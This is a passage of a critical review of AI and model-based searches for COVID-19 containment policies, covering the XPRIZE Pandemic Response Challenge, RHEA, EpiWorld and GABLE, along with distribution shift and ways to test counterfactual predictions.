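For several countries, prescriptors kept predicted cases flat while gradually lifting other NPIs and restricting schools and workplaces for much longer. Miikkulainen and colleagues concluded that prolonged indoor contact matters more than brief encounters. That is plausible, but it explains what the predictor had learned. Supporting the conclusion with data would have required countries with similar epidemics that reopened schools and workplaces while keeping other restrictions, and countries that did the reverse. By 18 May 2020 there were few of either.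 The predictor had to infer the effect of reopening schools mainly from what happened when governments closed them, usually alongside other measures and during a period of growing public alarm.

Some prescriptors also switched restrictions on and off, for example by opening workplaces one week and partly closing them the next. Miikkulainen and colleagues call this a creative solution and suggest that schools might open on fewer days per week. Hardly any government had alternated restrictions weekly when the researchers trained the predictor, so its forecasts for such schedules were extrapolations. Meyerson and colleagues note that Portugal and France adopted a weekly rhythm for a time.

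Whether alternation helps depends on how the effect of a half-strength measure compares with that of a full one. Suppose a full closure cuts β by 70%, from 0.6 to 0.18 per day, and the recovery rate is 0.2 per day. Closing every other week gives an average β of 0.39, so infections grow at 0.19 a day. A permanent closure at half strength uses the same number of stringency points, but under the transmission-rate formula it lowers β to 0.33 and growth to 0.13 a day. Alternation is therefore worse under this formula, though it would be better if half measures achieved almost nothing. The tracker's ordinal codes are not enough to determine which is true.

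The pattern may also come from the design of the search. The program rounds each output to a whole level, so a prescriptor whose output is near the boundary between two levels can flip between them as predicted growth rises and falls. Neither score penalises changes of policy, so a schedule that closes and reopens workplaces 13 times scores no worse than one long closure of the same total length.

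### What a point of stringency costs

Adding up policy levels treats every point as equally costly. In *Optimizing non-pharmaceutical intervention strategies against COVID-19 using artificial intelligence*, Janko, Reščič and colleagues (2023) compiled rough costs for the same measures. They took economic losses mostly from published studies of Western countries and used expert judgement to rate social costs from 1 to 12. The table gives the cost of each measure at its strictest level.

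| Measure | Points in the summed stringency | GDP lost while in force | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces closed | 3 | 22.0% | 11 |
| Schools closed | 3 | 3.9% | 11 |
| Gatherings limited to ten people | 4 | 1.4% | 10 |
| Borders closed | 4 | 6.6% | 2 |
| Public transport closed | 2 | 0.3% | 2 |
| Masks required everywhere outside the home | 4 | 0.03% | 5 |

Limiting gatherings adds a third more points to the sum than closing workplaces, but closing workplaces is estimated to reduce GDP about 16 times as much. Minimising points therefore favours keeping workplaces closed for a reason unrelated to the disease. Miikkulainen and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is only a proxy and suggest replacing it with indicators such as unemployment and consumer spending. With realistic economic costs, a search using the same predictor could well have recommended reopening workplaces early.

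### The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge

The XPRIZE challenge gave every team the same search problem. XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions, organised it with Cognizant, which sponsored it and supplied the example models and scoring software. Meyerson and colleagues report that 102 teams from 23 countries took part, with members including epidemiologists, policy experts and data scientists. The $500,000 prize was to be split between two winners.

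According to XPRIZE's *Challenge Guidelines* (2020), teams had to submit their predictors by 22 December 2020 and could not change them afterwards. The organisers then compared the forecasts with the cases that countries and regions later reported. At most 50 teams could advance to the second phase, with prescriptors due on 3 February 2021. A prescriptor had to produce up to ten plans of up to 90 days for each of 235 countries and regions. Each plan set the daily levels of 12 policies, the original eight plus public information, testing, contact tracing and face coverings. The levels can be combined in 7,776,000 ways on a single day, and Meyerson and colleagues put the number of possible 90-day schedules for one region at about 10⁶²⁰.

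The teams submitted 169 prescriptors. For each plan, the organisers used their standard predictor to estimate cases and a formula to compute weighted stringency. A prescriptor's score in a region was the number of others it dominated. The organisers scored them once with equal weights and three times with random weights, to test whether the prescriptors adapted when some policies were more burdensome than others. The random weights were not estimates of any policy's real burden. Judges also considered qualities such as usability and clear explanation.

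XPRIZE had planned to build the standard predictor partly from the best entries of the first phase. Meyerson and colleagues describe the one used as Cognizant's reference predictor. Janko and colleagues later compared it with their own model over 50 periods in each of 194 territories, and found that the Cognizant predictor's average error 70 days ahead was 5.9 times as large as their model's. The comparison may have favoured their own model, but the gap is wide. The period over which the organisers scored the plans included day 70.

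A second evaluation rewarded plans that contributed to better ones. *Phase 2*, the organisers' account, describes how they trained a neural network to imitate each submitted prescriptor, put all 169 networks into one population and evolved it for 100 generations in each of ten runs. Each team's score was its average share of the population's ancestry. The leading team's share was 21%, and the top three together had almost half. The method was reliable in that its results varied little between runs, but the standard predictor again supplied all the case numbers.

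### How the winners searched

The team from Valencia found that, in the standard predictor, each fixed combination of policies settles at the same growth ratio everywhere after about three weeks, so a table of these ratios would be enough to find the best combinations. Valencia IA4COVID's *Qualitative Phase 2 Document* reports that the team ran 54,652 of the 7.8 million combinations through the predictor for 21 countries and regions and recorded the ratio for each. The team also trained a simpler model to fill in the rest of the table, but rejected it because its average error was 0.0003 and ranking the combinations required a precision of about one ten-millionth.

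An error of 0.0003 in the daily ratio changes cases after 60 days by about 2%. The Cognizant predictor's error one day ahead, measured on real data in favourable conditions, was about 0.03. The search was therefore ranking policies by differences about 300,000 times smaller than the predictor's typical error, which are exact in the predictor's output but carry no information about epidemics.

In the trained model, workplace closing had the most influence on the predictor's growth ratio, with 33% of the total importance, followed by school closing with 16%. Cancelling public events and requiring face coverings came last. Valencia IA4COVID explained that nearly all countries had both measures, so the records contained little evidence of their effect. A low rank may therefore mean that a measure's effect is unknown. One of the team's two methods switched measures on in order of importance divided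 by cost, so an effective measure that nearly every country had adopted could come late in that order.

The team also tried evolving networks, as Cognizant had, but with only ten individuals in the population. Plans from its other two methods dominated every plan the networks produced, so it dropped the networks. The program turned combinations into schedules by dividing the period into blocks of at least 14 days and trying every sequence. In one example, 19 combinations in three blocks gave 6,859 schedules, of which 225 were on the Pareto front. The program then chose ten that covered a range of stringency and rarely changed policy, because every change burdens society. Lozano and colleagues could compare these schedules only with those of simpler prescriptors, using the predictor's forecasts, because no real outcomes existed.

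The other winner, JSI vs COVID, came from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana. Janko and colleagues, who include members of that team, describe an improved version of its method. A SEIRD model produces the forecasts, and a linear regression predicts how the model's rates change with the policies in force. The regression at first gave public information campaigns an implausibly large effect, because almost every government ran them all the time. The team corrected that coefficient by hand, using another study. An evolutionary search then tested 50,000 plans per case, each made up of 14-day blocks. Allowing weekly changes improved the results negligibly, and only after about 230,000 evaluations, which doesn't support the idea that changing policies weekly is especially effective.

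Cancelling public events has the largest coefficient in the Ljubljana model but was among the least important policies in the Valencian analysis. Workplace closing, which ranked first in the Valencian analysis, has a notably smaller coefficient in the Ljubljana model, which Janko and colleagues attribute to its overlap with other measures. Although both teams started from the Oxford tracker's records, their searches would favour quite different restrictions.

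In 50 test cases, Janko and colleagues found plans that had as many infections as the real policy at 47% lower cost on average, or 69% fewer infections at the same cost. They say this holds "at least when evaluated with our methodology". The search selected each plan because its predicted results were good, so the real gains would probably be smaller.

### RHEA: evolving the experts' plans

In 2024, Meyerson and colleagues used the 169 prescriptors again, applying a method called RHEA (Realizing Human Expertise through AI). As in the competition's second evaluation, they trained a neural network to imitate each prescriptor, this time on 212,400 examples, and then evolved the population for 100 generations. For comparison, they evolved another population from random weights. RHEA's plans dominated about three-quarters of the Pareto front formed by the imitations of the experts' prescriptors.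 Evolution from random weights also found some improvements, but far fewer.

Every estimate of what a plan would achieve came from the competition's reference predictor, although the paper's abstract describes the policies as more effective "as evaluated based on real-world data". The real data were the case histories from which the simulations start and the distribution of stringency levels that Meyerson and colleagues used to estimate which plans governments would choose. RHEA beat the search that started from nothing, which is good evidence that experts' plans are a useful starting point for a search, but not that the resulting policies would have prevented more infections.

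RHEA's plans also went beyond the experts' by using fewer kinds of measure, changing them more often and following a stronger weekly rhythm. Meyerson and colleagues present these as solutions that people may miss. However, the cost score does not penalise changes, and the predictor's training data probably contained few examples of frequent changes. Errors in the predictor and the cost score are therefore most likely to create apparent improvements in plans like these. Meyerson and colleagues caution that approximation errors can compound when people apply such policies, and recommend uncertainty measures and human oversight.

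### What governments did with the tools

The Valencian government was the most closely involved. Since March 2020 it had used the team's survey of citizens, which collected over 500,000 answers from Spain, Italy, Germany and Brazil. The survey asked, among other things, whether people complied with restrictions and whether they would support more. Lozano and colleagues report that the government also used the case forecasts it received during the winter wave.

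In its entry to the second phase, Valencia IA4COVID wrote that the government planned to use the prescriptor as a key tool in the following months. In 2022, Lozano and colleagues still listed developing the prescriptor within the government as future work. Neither account includes an example of a restriction that the government imposed or lifted on the prescriptor's advice. The documented use is of forecasts under the policies then in force, and the evidence is strongest for forecasts of that kind.

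Janko and colleagues built a web tool for Slovenia that lets a policymaker change a proposed plan and run the forecast again. Few governments still had NPIs against COVID-19 by 2023, and Janko and colleagues saw the tool's main value in preparing for future pandemics. Meyerson and colleagues had not yet tested RHEA with its intended users, though they say that some teams in the challenge worked with local governments.

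### Optimal control of a compartmental model

Engineers have long used optimal control theory to calculate the best sequence of actions for a system with known equations, and compartmental models are such systems. Sameni (2021), in *Model-based Prediction and Optimal Control of Pandemics by Non-pharmaceutical Interventions*, applied it to the 12 policies of the XPRIZE challenge, in which Sameni's team at Emory University was a finalist. The model keeps the SIR equations for susceptible and infectious people and adds one for the contact rate:

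dβ/dt = κ × (h(u) − β)

Here u is the list of policy levels, h(u) is the contact rate that those policies eventually produce, and κ determines how quickly they take effect. The aim is to minimise

(1 − ε) × (total new infections) + ε × (total weighted stringency)

over a fixed period. Repeating the calculation for values of ε between 0 and 1 traces out a Pareto front, much as the evolutionary search does.

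The theory reduces this to a choice at each moment. Let λ be the amount by which the total would rise if the contact rate were slightly higher at that moment. The best policy levels then minimise ε × (weighted stringency) + κ × λ × h(u). If each extra level of measure k lowers h by a fixed amount eₖ and has weight wₖ, the solution is to apply the measure in full when eₖ/wₖ is greater than ε/(κ × λ), and otherwise not at all. As an epidemic becomes more threatening, λ rises and more measures pass the threshold, in order of estimated effect per unit of weight. The Valencian team's greedy method used much the same order. A measure moves up this order if the modeller overestimates its effect, so optimal control exploits errors in a compartmental model just as evolutionary search exploits errors in a network.

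Optimisation can also fit a policy too closely to the model's parameters. In one example, a government faces the disease with an R₀ of 3 from the earlier table of temporary restrictions. It imposes one restriction near the start and keeps it until infections have almost died out. Optimising the restriction's strength to minimise total infections gives a 45% cut in transmission. The model predicts that 67% of the population will be infected, leaving exactly a third susceptible, so no new wave follows. If the measures actually cut transmission by 60%, the rebound brings the total to 87%. If they cut it by only 35%, the total is 78%. An error in either direction makes the result worse than predicted, because a 45% cut already gives the lowest total the model allows.

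A compartmental model leaves a search fewer errors to exploit than a learned forecaster does, because it ties infections to the number of people left to infect. An epidemiologist can also look up the eₖ behind a suspicious recommendation.

### EpiWorld: language models inside a learned simulator

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the evolved prescriptor with a large language model. The predictor, called a world model, is a neural network that forecasts cases, hospital admissions and deaths for all US states a week at a time. Its inputs are three weeks of surveillance data, fixed characteristics of each state, travel between states and the levels of 13 policies.

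The language model proposes a policy using fixed rules, standard epidemiological tools and lessons from earlier simulations. The rules, derived from guidance by bodies such as the World Health Organization, limit how strict a policy may be at each stage of an epidemic. The tools estimate quantities such as Rₜ. The lessons come from another language-model step, which checks a batch of simulated epidemics for failures such as late action or a rebound, and records how to adjust the tools' parameters in similar states.

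Memon and colleagues trained the world model on data from December 2020 to September 2021 and tested it on the Omicron wave of early 2022. They also used two synthetic datasets generated by compartmental simulators of COVID-19 and influenza. The next table shows the change in total hospital admissions over eight weeks relative to the policies in the historical record.

| Method | Omicron, real US data | Synthetic COVID-19 | Synthetic influenza |
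|---|---|---|---|
| EpiPolicy-RL (reinforcement learning) | −22.2% | −8.2% | −12.4% |
| ADIOS (evolved decision rules) | −33.4% | −12.5% | −18.6% |
| EpidRLearn (reinforcement learning) | −37.5% | −13.9% | −20.9% |
| EpiWorld, language model alone | −46.0% | −17.1% | −25.6% |
| EpiWorld with rules and tools | −48.0% | −17.8% | −26.7% |
| EpiWorld with lessons as well | −59.3% | −22.0% | −33.0% |

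The 59% for the Omicron wave is an estimate from the same world model used to choose the policies. That model learned from confounded observational records of US states. Its forecasts were also not the best available. The paper's results table gives an error of 0.414 for EpiWorld on the Omicron data and 0.310 for a model of the kind that Flaxman and colleagues used in 2020, with policy effects estimated in advance, although the paper's text reports that EpiWorld had the lowest error at the peak. The 95% intervals from five versions of the world model contained about 68% of outcomes.

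Because a policy might score well by exploiting the world model, Memon and colleagues reran the synthetic COVID-19 policies in the simulator that had generated the data. The six methods ranked in the same order, and EpiWorld's reduction rose from 22.0% to 25.5%. This is a much better check than the XPRIZE entries or RHEA received, but on an easier problem. The synthetic policy is a single scale with five steps, which gives a search far less room to find errors in the model than 13 separate measures do. The timing of the synthetic policies also came from real stay-at-home records, not the simulated cases, so the confounding that affects real data was probably weak or absent. The check can't be repeated for the real Omicron wave, because no such simulator exists for it.

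For all six methods in the table, the reduction for influenza is almost exactly 56% of the reduction on the real data, and the reduction for synthetic COVID-19 is almost exactly 37% of it. Three experiments with different data, diseases and sets of policies would not normally produce such constant ratios, so the columns should not count as three independent confirmations.

The score also counts only hospital admissions. At least one competitor, ADIOS, searched for policies under a penalty for stringency, so it may have accepted more admissions in return for milder measures. In a separate test at matched strictness, a fixed rule without a language model achieved 59% of the language model's reduction, which suggests that the choice of timing and place contributed. The fixed rules did not strictly bind the language model. Of 2,640 decisions on the real data, 41% fell outside the permitted range,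 mostly because the model kept masks and testing in place while a wave was declining.

The lessons brought the largest improvement, but their benefit appears to depend on the world model's errors. The world model predicts too many admissions for the Omicron wave, and Memon and colleagues explain that one lesson corrects this bias by shrinking an estimate. When they applied the same lessons to the synthetic COVID-19 model, which predicts too few admissions, admissions rose by 12%. Part of the gain on real data may therefore come from adapting to one simulator rather than from better policy.

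For Ohio during the Delta wave, the language model recommended masks, testing, contact tracing and protection for vulnerable people, without broad closures. The predicted reduction in peak hospital burden was 1.68 per 100,000 people, or about 6%. The world model's average error in reproducing Ohio's actual course was 1.56 per 100,000.

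## What happened when the epidemic or the response changed

A plan found by searching inside a model covers the weeks or months ahead, and in that time the epidemic may stop resembling the one in the model's data. Between 2020 and 2022, new variants spread faster, vaccines protected many people, that protection waned, the public tired of restrictions, and laboratories changed whom they tested. Statisticians call such a gap between a model's training data and the conditions in which people use it "distribution shift".

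### A faster variant under the same restrictions

*Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the Delta variant was 67% more transmissible than Alpha, the variant it replaced in England in 2021. If restrictions hold Rₜ at 0.9 for an older variant and people are infectious for five days, infections fall by 2% a day. Under the same restrictions, a variant 67% more transmissible has an Rₜ of 1.5, so infections grow by 10% a day and double in a week.

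A compartmental model without the variant will keep projecting a decline. To correct it, a modeller has to learn that the variant exists, estimate its advantage and multiply β by 1.67, usually in a separate set of infectious compartments. To represent vaccination, the modeller has to add a flow out of the susceptible compartment, and to represent waning immunity, a flow back into it. These additions take time and data, but an epidemiologist can see from the equations which process is missing.

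The Cognizant predictor has no input for variants or vaccination. According to *AI-based Intervention Recommendations for COVID-19*, case histories reflect both implicitly, so the model adapts as counts change. This is largely true for forecasts of a few days, because the network receives the last 21 days of growth. In longer forecasts the adaptation fades, and after about three weeks the predicted growth ratio depends only on the policies, as the Valencian team found. If the network learned that ratio from an older variant, it will forecast that the new wave will decline under restrictions that can no longer stop it.

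Daily retraining only partly fixes the problem. Once the training data include both variants, the same policy levels coincide with a 2% daily fall in some months and a 10% daily rise in others. More than three weeks ahead, the network has no input that distinguishes these periods, so it learns a growth rate in between, and its forecast looks as certain as before.

Vaccination also distorts what a network learns about policies. Governments lifted restrictions as more people gained protection, so many weeks in the 2021 records combine lenient policies with modest growth. A network trained on these records without vaccination data will underestimate the effect of restrictions, and therefore the danger of reopening in a country where few people are vaccinated or protection has waned.

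### Italy in March 2020 and a new target in 2021

The predictor's clearest documented failure was its forecast for Italy from 16 March 2020, which was far too low even though no new variant was involved. Miikkulainen and colleagues date the Italian lockdown from 23 February. By that dating, the whole 21-day input window fell within the lockdown, so the network received three weeks of strict policy together with steep growth. In its training data, strict policies mostly coincided with slowing epidemics, and it forecast a slowdown for Italy too.

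Miikkulainen and colleagues suggested differences in age and compliance as explanations, but their list of data problems includes another possible explanation. Italy imposed some measures regionally, and a national code represents these poorly. The measures of 23 February covered only a few northern towns, so the recorded lockdown was at first much weaker than the lockdowns in the training data. The network could not detect this difference, though its wide uncertainty band for Italy gave at least some warning.

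The predictor assumed that immunity lasts, which later became a problem. Miikkulainen and colleagues noted that an extra factor could represent people who had lost their immunity. If 15% of a population has a recorded infection and the network's ratio settles at 1.02, the program multiplies that ratio by 0.85, the share without a recorded infection. It then forecasts that cases will fall by 13% a day, halving every five days. If a variant can reinfect people who have already been infected, cases may be rising instead.

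In October 2021 the developers adopted a new target, cases per 100,000 people, which relaxes the assumption about immunity but depends more on testing. If one country detects 40% of infections and another detects 10%, identical epidemics produce the same growth ratios, but the first country's case rate is four times as high. A lasting change in testing also shifts the case rate permanently but affects the growth ratio only briefly.

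The project's page gives no accuracy figures for the Delta or Omicron waves. Its daily updates ended in January 2023, after the Oxford tracker stopped covering most places. In late 2021, Zehtabian and colleagues reported low accuracy over several months, which gives no reason for confidence.

### Sweden, April 2020

Sweden had no lockdown in the spring of 2020, so its epidemic tested what models predicted for milder policies. An individual-based model released that April, built on the approach of Report 9, simulated all 10 million residents. Its abstract gives a median of 96,000 deaths by the end of June under the existing policy, with an interval from 52,000 to 183,000. Elsewhere the same work gives 96,000 for no mitigation at all and estimates that the existing policy would lower it by about 15%, to roughly 82,000. The model also projected that demand for intensive care would reach more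 than 40 times normal capacity.

About 5,300 people in Sweden had died of COVID-19 by the end of June. Sjödin, Johansson and colleagues (2020) found in *COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden* that a scenario with intensive-care demand just above 500 beds, close to the normal capacity of 526, fit the data well.

Sweden adopted the policy assumed in the model, but people did not behave as assumed. In the model, older pupils and students stayed at home, people over 70 kept their distance and most people with symptoms isolated, while everyone else carried on as before. In *The lockdown effect*, Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) found substantial voluntary restraint in Swedish mobility data, although less than they estimate a lockdown would have produced. *A comparison of COVID-19 epidemiological indicators in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, and Finland* suggests that international news and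 fear of the disease may have kept people at home.

The model's error began before its scenarios diverged. Its strictest scenario closed schools and non-essential businesses on 10 April and had 90% of people keep their distance, yet it reduced deaths only about threefold, to around 30,000. By 10 April, simulated infections had been doubling every three or five days since 21 March, a 16- to 100-fold increase. The developers had calibrated this growth partly to deaths up to 6 April, and most of those who died had caught the virus weeks earlier, before many Swedes changed their behaviour.

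Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, scored this and other early models on intensive-care occupancy in Stockholm. The April model had an average error of 868%, and a later version 931%. Projections by Sweden's Public Health Agency were off by 224% to 346%. Sjödin and colleagues' model had the smallest error, 14%, but they had calibrated it on data up to the end of May, after the peak. An earlier version, calibrated on data up to the peak, had an error of 22%.

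Sjödin and colleagues had also published five scenarios, with between 5,000 and 41,000 deaths by 1 September. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* reviews what appears to be the earlier version and calls its predictions of deaths and intensive-care demand "way off the mark". Both verdicts can be fair, depending on which scenario counts as the prediction. Gerlee and colleagues complain that many teams left this unclear. Sjödin and colleagues, for example, set out to build scenarios but used "predict" or "prediction" 16 times.

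Nobody could score the predictions of total infections, because for the first month Sweden tested only patients ill enough to enter hospital, and as testing expanded, mild cases became the majority of those recorded.

### England reopens, July 2021

England planned to remove its last legal limits on social contact, a change known as Step 4, on 21 June 2021. *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), issued on 9 June by SPI-M-O, the British government's advisory group of modellers, reported that every model of reopening on 21 June showed a large resurgence in infections and hospital admissions. The government postponed Step 4 to 19 July, so later hospital figures cannot show whether the projections for a June reopening were right.

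SPI-M-O's second summary (2021), of 7 July, reported that many scenarios for the new date peaked well below the wave of January 2021, but that a wave of similar or larger size remained possible. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM, 2021) projected 6,000 to 9,000 deaths in its most optimistic scenario. Much of the variation between projections came from guesses about behaviour. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England*, for instance, models contacts rising by 40%, 70% or 100% over 11 weeks.

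This time the legal change happened on the assumed date, but people did not behave as any scenario assumed. Keeling and colleagues, whose University of Warwick team produced some of the projections, compared them with the data. Contacts jumped during the European football championship in late June and early July, then dropped when the health service's app told many people to isolate. None of the team's seven scenarios included either event. Hospital admissions plateaued at a high level for about four months instead of forming one wave.

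Most of the data still fell within the combined range of the Warwick intervals, but this is modest support for the projections because the range covered seven assumptions about behaviour and was therefore wide. Keeling and colleagues consider the projections useful for policy and describe their comparison as qualitative. The accuracy of their June projections depended on the assumed vaccine protection. With the default estimates the model overestimated admissions, but with optimistic estimates and reopening on 19 July the data stayed within the interval until September.

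The Warwick projections of March 2021 matched hospital data better than their assumptions justified. With a 10% seasonal reduction in transmission, their median agreed very well with the data until the peak in late July. But the model left out Delta and assumed that people would return to normal life faster than they did, and these errors offset each other. If real contacts are 60% of the assumed level and the real variant is 67% more transmissible than the assumed one, transmission is about what the model projected.

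The model would score well, but it could mislead an official deciding whether to keep restrictions, because it assumed that people's behaviour would change with the law. Keeling and colleagues found that people became more cautious quickly when restrictions began and relaxed slowly when they ended. A model in which everyone relaxes at once will overestimate the effect in the weeks after a restriction is lifted.

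### Wrong assumptions or wrong models

A projection can miss because its scenario did not happen or because the model would have been wrong even if it had. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate these causes for 14 public rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead under four scenarios.

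Most scenarios in the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub came in pairs, such as 70% and 80% vaccine coverage, chosen so that the true value would fall between them. Of the 19 pairs that Howerton and colleagues could check, this worked for 14. In 7 of the 14 rounds, variants not included in the scenarios became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The organisers cancelled a further round before its release because Omicron had arrived.

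Howerton and colleagues next scored the projections only for the scenarios closest to reality, and only until an unanticipated variant made up half of infections. This removes most of the error due to wrong assumptions. The combined projection's 95% intervals contained about 79% of outcomes, compared with about 40% for a typical individual model. The paper describes the 79% as near target, which is generous. The combined projection's WIS was better than that of a no-change forecast, by 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths, but worse than that of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which used more recent data.

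| Projections | Were the assumptions close to reality? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, Rounds 6 and 7 | Yes for the variant's transmissibility; for vaccination only in Round 6 | Missed the timing and size of the wave; worst scores of any period |
| First Omicron wave, Rounds 11 and 12 | Yes, for transmissibility and severity | Captured the weekly course well over three months |
| Waning immunity, Round 13 | Yes for the speed of waning | Poor on every measure |
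| Boosters and later variants, Rounds 14 to 16 | Yes for vaccination only in Round 14 | Good scores; size of waves roughly right, timing less so |

The Delta projections failed even though they assumed roughly the right transmissibility. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people relaxed their precautions during the lull in early summer. A compartmental model can therefore include a new variant's transmissibility and still omit the processes that matter most.

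Omicron was easier to project because early data from South Africa informed the scenarios, the variant could infect many people who already had immunity, and behaviour was fairly stable. For cases and hospital admissions, the scenario projections beat the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts. This shows that compartmental and other scenario models can anticipate a wave months ahead if they are given the right inputs in time.

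In 18 of 42 comparisons, projections that relied on less accurate assumptions, or continued past a variant's arrival, scored better than those expected to do best. Howerton and colleagues take this as a sign that the combined projection was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. They lacked suitable data to check the assumptions about NPIs in the early rounds, so the evaluation is much more informative about vaccines and variants than about restrictions.

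### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A warning can change the behaviour that its forecast assumed. Keeling and colleagues found that people in England became more careful in June 2021, when concern about Delta was growing and restrictions had just loosened. In December 2021, warnings about Omicron changed behaviour markedly without a change in the law. Their estimates cannot separate the effect of published projections from that of news about the variants, but both probably contributed.

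When the public reacts to forecasts, ordinary scoring can favour a forecast that leads to more hospital admissions. Suppose that 10,000 people will need hospital care next month if nobody reacts, and that the public prevents one admission for every two forecast. If a team forecasts 10,000 admissions, there will be 5,000, and the forecast will appear to have been wrong by a factor of two. If it forecasts 6,667, there will be 6,667, and the forecast will appear exactly right even though 1,667 more people were admitted.

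The team could instead publish a scenario projection of 10,000 admissions if behaviour stays as it is. That projection remains correct when people react, but checking it requires measuring how much behaviour changed. If warnings make people careful, the records will also contain surges that ended with no change in policy, and a neural forecaster retrained on them may learn that surges tend to end by themselves.

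People can use the same reasoning to excuse almost any failed projection, so it needs evidence. It does not explain why the April projection for Sweden failed. Deaths there peaked in mid-April, within days of the projection's release, and most of the people who died then had caught the virus weeks before, so transmission had already slowed for other reasons.

### A network trained on one disease and used for another

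Miikkulainen and colleagues asked whether a model trained on China's data would have worked for Iran and Italy, but left the question for future work. Transferring a model to a different pathogen is harder because the biology changes as well as the country. People's response to a policy might carry over, including how many contacts they give up when schools close and how long they comply. The model would have to relearn the growth rate, the delay before infections appear in the data and which age groups spread the disease.

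The Cognizant predictor does not keep these parts separate. Its g is the fraction by which a policy cuts the growth ratio, and that depends on the disease. For the earlier example disease, with an R₀ of 3 and a five-day infectious period, a policy that cuts contacts by 30% lowers the daily growth ratio from 1.40 to 1.22, so g is about 0.13. An influenza-like disease with an R₀ of 1.5 and a four-day infectious period would have a ratio of 1.125 without the policy. The same 30% cut would lower this to 1.0125, and 1,000 daily cases would become about 2,100 after sixty days. A network that applies the old g of 0.13 gets a ratio of 0.98 and forecasts about 300, so it wrongly predicts that the policy will make the epidemic shrink.

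A compartmental modeller can carry over the 30% cut and enter new values of β₀ and γ, but this assumes that the contacts people give up matter equally for both diseases. Closing schools will do more against an infection that spreads mainly among children than against one that spreads mainly among adults.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents GABLE, a hybrid system that models behaviour and biology separately. A language model receives diaries of the contacts that French people recorded before the pandemic and decides which contacts each person would keep under the current restrictions and level of illness. GABLE turns these decisions into contact rates between age groups, and a compartmental model calculates the resulting epidemic, which then influences the next week's decisions.

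Mao and colleagues tested GABLE on 13 four-week forecasts during France's second wave in autumn 2020. Its average WIS was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same compartmental model driven by mobility data. The largest errors came just before the second lockdown, because the forecasts assumed that existing policies would continue. When restrictions tightened, GABLE's four-week-ahead forecasts of contacts averaged 50% above its later estimates, which used the actual policies.

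The prompts in this experiment described only a febrile respiratory disease, without naming COVID-19 or giving dates, and results stayed similar when the researchers removed further clues or told the model which epidemic it was. This suggests that the language model did not depend on recognising the pandemic. But the epidemic was COVID-19 in France, and the model's training text may have included accounts of how people behaved during it. Mao and colleagues say that tests in new epidemics are still needed. A diary of face-to-face contacts would also be of little use for a disease that spreads through water or mosquitoes, even if the language model predicted perfectly who would stay at home.

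## How a counterfactual prediction can be tested

GABLE's forecasts for France in autumn 2020 assumed that the policies in force would continue, and they were least accurate when the government tightened those policies. A minister would want to know whether the model correctly predicts the effect of tightening. This can't be tested directly, because nobody observed the same weeks in France without a lockdown. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each of which checks only some of the assumptions behind a counterfactual prediction.

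### What a forecasting benchmark leaves open

In *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, Memon and colleagues describe forecasts as conditional extrapolations, which project past trends forward under a model's assumptions. They illustrate the limits of such forecasts with two simulations of hospital admissions that share the same history. One follows the real policies, and the other has earlier vaccine eligibility and stricter mask rules. The curves separate once the policies differ, so a model that uses only the shared history cannot produce both.

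A benchmark contains only outcomes under the policies that governments chose. If every government closes schools during a surge, two networks can make completely different predictions for a surge with schools open and still get equal scores, no matter how many surges the benchmark includes.

Forecasting benchmarks are still useful. If a model forecasts badly under the policies in force, there is little reason to trust its predictions for other policies, and a benchmark that covers many policy changes provides some information about their effects. Using a different kind of model does not solve the problem by itself. Memon and colleagues favour world models, which simulate how the hidden state of an epidemic responds to actions, but these have to learn from the same records. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden state is hard to determine from noisy and delayed data.

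Memon and colleagues' own experiment with CovidLLM has this weakness. CovidLLM predicted that hospital admissions would fall by 46.5% over six weeks under policies proposed by GPT-4o-mini, compared with a 37.1% fall under the real policies. If the 37.1% is the fall that hospitals recorded, as the paper's wording suggests, the difference also includes CovidLLM's forecasting error. The paper also reports that 44.8% of the proposed policy levels matched the real ones, which measures how well GPT-4o-mini imitated governments, not whether its advice was good. It lists counterfactual validity among the things that future evaluations should measure.

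### Replaying the policies that governments adopted

In a replay, researchers start a model at a past date and give it no later information except the policies that the government went on to adopt. They can then score its prediction against the recorded outcome under those policies. A replay separates errors in predicting policy from errors in predicting its effects, which an ordinary forecast mixes.

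Arık and colleagues ran an early version of this test on Google's hybrid model. They replaced its forecasts of future restrictions with the actual restrictions, and the errors for cumulative cases and deaths fell on all but one of the dates they tested. They call this test and another on simulated data "only partial solutions", and say that stronger conclusions would need rigorous experiments.

Mao and colleagues replayed French policies from 13 weekly starting dates between 14 September and 7 December 2020. GABLE's predictions of hospital admissions were off by an average of 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead, and its 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes. At four weeks its predictions were on average 12.2% too low, so it somewhat overstated how far admissions would fall.

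The most informative replay starts on 26 October, just before the second lockdown. With the lockdown as an input, GABLE underestimated admissions over the next four weeks by 9.7%. With the October measures left in place instead, it projected 45.8% more admissions than with the lockdown, or about 32% more than France recorded. GABLE therefore responded to the lockdown in the right direction and by a plausible amount.

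In six of the 13 replays, the change of policy altered GABLE's projection for the fourth week by no more than 5% of actual admissions, so those replays mostly test ordinary forecasting. Nearly all the replays with large changes concern the same lockdown. The study therefore provides one strong test of tightening in one country and a weaker test of the later relaxation.

### How a replay can succeed with the wrong policy effect

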